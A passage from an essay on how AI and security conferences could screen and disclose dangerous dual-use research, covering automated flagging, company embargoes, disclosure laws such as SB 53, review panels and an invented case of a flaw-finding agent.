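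Sharma and colleagues did not check the flags against a large number of human judgements. A second language model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flags depends heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4.1's repeated scores agreed well enough for exploratory research on only 8 of the 17 signs, and did not reach the usual standard for reliable conclusions on any of them. Abstracts also leave out most of the details that someone would need to do harm. A conference could use such a search to choose papers for a person to read, but could not rely on it to determine which are dangerous.

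### Four obstacles

Conferences usually see a paper too late to keep it secret. USENIX, like NeurIPS, allows preprints. AI projects often take less than seven months, while the big conferences meet once a year, according to *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025). Banning preprints would delay thousands of harmless papers for the sake of a few dangerous ones. USENIX partly gets around this by judging what authors did before they submitted, which gives a researcher who wants to publish there a reason to warn a software company before the conference sees the paper. The rule works only if researchers know about it before they post anything.

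Companies are a harder problem because they hold the most capable models and choose what to publish about them. In *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025), the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look bad compared with rivals, though a person close to DeepMind said it did not block papers on security flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI held back models and methods for safety reasons in 2026.

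A conference has no power over papers that companies never submit, but company researchers still submit many. A conference could ask these researchers whether they withheld anything for safety or for business reasons, since reviewers now have no easy way to tell.

Volunteers may also lack the expertise to judge danger. Reviewers at a security conference know how attacks work, but a machine learning conference may have nobody who can tell whether a protein-design model would help someone make a toxin. Only 7 of the 20 security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed had any ethics training, and the team considered this lack of training a major obstacle. A conference could recruit a few outside specialists for hard cases, but not enough to read every submission.

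Finally, reviewing a dangerous paper spreads it to more people. At NeurIPS, at least five people can read each submission, and an ethics flag brings in more. They must keep the submission confidential and may not give it to language models that NeurIPS has not approved. Some reviewers elsewhere probably ignore such rules. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 were written entirely by language models. Unless those reviewers ran the models on their own computers, they gave the papers to outside companies.

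Conferences also publish material that authors may have expected to stay private. ICML releases the original submissions and supplementary files of accepted papers, so deleting a dangerous passage from the final version achieves little. This is easier to fix than the other obstacles, since ICML could exempt a few papers. Confidentiality matters less if a preprint is already online.

### Who should lead

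Venues have a good claim to set the norm for academic research. Happe and Cito's sample shows that small groups can build agents for attacking computers and make them available to anyone. Such a group may never deal with a company's safety team or a regulator, but it probably wants to publish. Conferences also reach authors in many countries and can change their rules within a year. According to Hantke and colleagues, 22.3% of papers at the four leading security conferences in 2024 contained terms related to research ethics. Such terms had been largely absent until the late 2000s. The growth came before any of the four required an ethics section, although their organisers had by then spent a decade adding ethics to their calls for papers. This suggests that a research community can change its habits, though mentioning ethics is not the same as preventing harm.

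The case for leaving the job to companies and governments is that they can act on what they learn. A company can add safeguards to a model or delay its release, and a government can warn hospitals or power companies, order tests and use secret intelligence. A conference can do none of this, and its program chairs would have to rely on the company's own account of any model that no outsider has used.

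Governments can also compel disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, companies that train AI models using the most computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety.

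SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries resulting from the theft of model weights. A laboratory finding that a model could help with an attack is not by itself an incident, though it should appear in the risk assessment. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will usually require developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

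These laws cover a handful of companies and almost no university groups. They regulate how developers manage risk, but don't determine how much of an attack method a researcher can put in a paper. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide embarrassing results, and governments may want to keep a weakness secret so their own spies can use it.

Other researchers would restrict publication only rarely. Defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it, and outsiders need the details to check a company's claims. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, argued that manipulators could already buy the know-how, while defenders lacked measurements of the problem. Withholding details is also a poor sign that researchers took care. In Happe and Cito's sample, authors who released code or attack instructions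 mentioned misuse more often than those who did not (70% versus 44%) and were just as likely to report a concrete countermeasure (15% in each group).

A power to restrict research can also be used for other purposes. Sahoo and colleagues want institutions to be able to veto some military and surveillance uses of research, but they acknowledge that governments have suppressed inconvenient findings in the name of national security. They would therefore limit the veto to the transfer and deployment of technology, not research or publication. Restricting publication would also favor companies and governments that already have the withheld information.

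That argument is strong against giving a conference broad power to suppress results, but much weaker against requiring authors to warn a software company before publishing. Venues are best placed to set rules for what academic authors do before publication. They are poorly placed to decide what governments and companies should reveal about systems that no reviewer can examine.

### Five possible designs

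The easiest reform is a form on dual use. Sahoo and colleagues propose that authors state foreseeable military applications, uses they object to, and conditions on use, and that the conference publish these statements with the paper. Authors would probably write general warnings, as they often did in impact statements, and a stated objection has no legal force unless it is part of a licence. Publishing a list of misuses could also suggest them to people who had not thought of them.

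Happe and Cito suggest better questions, which ask what concrete steps prevent harm and what harm remains. A short confidential form could ask whom the authors warned and when, what they left out of the paper, and who can get the omitted material. Program chairs could check most of those answers by asking for an email or a link. The form would catch authors who had not thought about disclosure, but not those who lie.

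A small confidential panel could examine the few papers that raise serious concerns. Security conferences have a model for this. In 2022 USENIX asked 15 experienced members of its program committee to handle ethical problems that reviewers had flagged. Typically, one or two members of such a panel read the paper, question its authors through the submission system and make a recommendation to the program chairs, who decide.

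The panel would need a strict filter. ICML received 24,371 submissions in 2026. If 15 panellists each read five papers, with two readers per paper, they could handle 37 papers, or about one submission in 650. An automatic search that flagged 1% of submissions, as in the biology study, would leave about 244 papers. Someone would then have to use the authors' forms and a quick reading to set aside five in six of those before the panel began. The search software should run on the conference's own computers, as *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* proposes for journals, so that no paper goes to an outside company.

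The panel's advice would also need enforcement. When Nishi and colleagues traced flagged and rejected papers to later versions, they found that authors had changed the methods or procedures in question in only 17% of them. For accepted papers, program chairs could make the panel's most important requests a condition of publication.

Conferences could also give full credit to papers whose authors withhold some material. The researchers who studied AI search published their measurements but withheld the templates and tools that would have made manipulation easier. They might later release material that lets others check the results but not reuse the method. Authors who withhold material currently risk lower scores from reviewers who want to see the code.

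But authors could abuse such a rule by calling a trade secret a safety risk, or by hiding a result that doesn't hold up. Someone independent should therefore test the withheld part before the paper is accepted. USENIX already has a committee that checks whether authors' materials are available and, on request, whether they work. A few of its members could test the withheld part in private. Authors would also have to say how qualified researchers could apply for access and who would decide.

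A requirement to test every new model for dangerous capabilities would be much harder to justify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says the science of such testing is still at an early stage, and notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share. Thousands of authors present small models or minor variations on existing ones, and testing them all would waste money. A test that finds no danger might also falsely reassure readers, because someone could later improve the model or find a better way to prompt it. A conference could limit the requirement to new models that are unusually capable or designed for a risky field, such as altering viruses. Large companies could submit the risk assessments they already publish under SB 53.

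The remaining option is to refer dangerous findings to a clearinghouse. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed one. Companies and independent researchers who discovered a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for a particular risk, who would ideally have time to respond before the public heard about the capability. AI companies would also publish procedures for outside researchers to report problems.

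A program chair who learns that a model could help someone attack a power grid has no obvious person to call. A coordinator would solve this problem, which a conference can't, and could also spot patterns across reports from different laboratories. But the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed widely agreed that current definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. Researchers unsure of the definition might flood the coordinator with trivial reports or fail to send serious ones.

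The proposal also relied partly on reporting duties under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. IAPS limited the proposal to American companies, law and government. An international conference could not easily require Chinese authors to report their discoveries to the US government, especially after the sanctions dispute at NeurIPS in March 2026. Authors would need a choice of national agencies or a trusted international body, and neither exists yet for many AI capabilities. They can already report ordinary software flaws to CISA and similar organisations.

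### One paper through the process

The most workable of these designs combines a short confidential form, a small panel and full credit for papers with parts withheld. Authors would report to an outside agency when the finding affects more than one product. No major machine learning conference has such a system, so the following case is invented.

Suppose a university group builds an AI agent that finds flaws in the software that controls doors, lifts and heating in large buildings. In tests, the agent finds three previously unknown flaws in a popular product. The group tells the manufacturer the same day and does not post a preprint. Six weeks later, it submits a paper that describes the experiments and success rates but leaves out the agent's code and the details of the flaws. On the confidential form, the group says when it warned the manufacturer, lists what it left out and proposes letting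 building-security researchers apply for the code.

A panel chair reads the form and assigns the paper to a panellist and an outside expert on building systems. They run the agent on a computer the conference controls and confirm that it performs as the authors claim. The ordinary reviewers never receive the code. They get a short note on the test and judge the paper's originality and methods as usual, without marking it down for the missing material.

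The two examiners notice that one diagram reveals where to look for a flaw, and ask the authors to remove it. By then the manufacturer has fixed two of the flaws, but fixing the third requires an engineer to visit each building. The program chairs accept the paper on condition that the authors delete the diagram and keep the code restricted. They delay publication until the conference opens and keep the original submission private. Because the agent might work against other manufacturers' products, the authors also report it to their national cybersecurity agency, which can warn companies the group doesn't know about.

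The published paper states that the authors withheld the code for security reasons and that two independent experts tested it, and it explains how to apply for access. Other researchers can criticise the experiments, and defenders can apply for the agent. A dishonest applicant might still get the agent, and some buildings may still have the third flaw when the paper appears.

If the group had posted the code online before submitting, the panel could only have recommended rejecting the paper for breaking the disclosure rule. That might deter the next group, but it would not protect the buildings. If the authors refused to remove the diagram, the conference could reject the paper, but they could still post it online the same afternoon.
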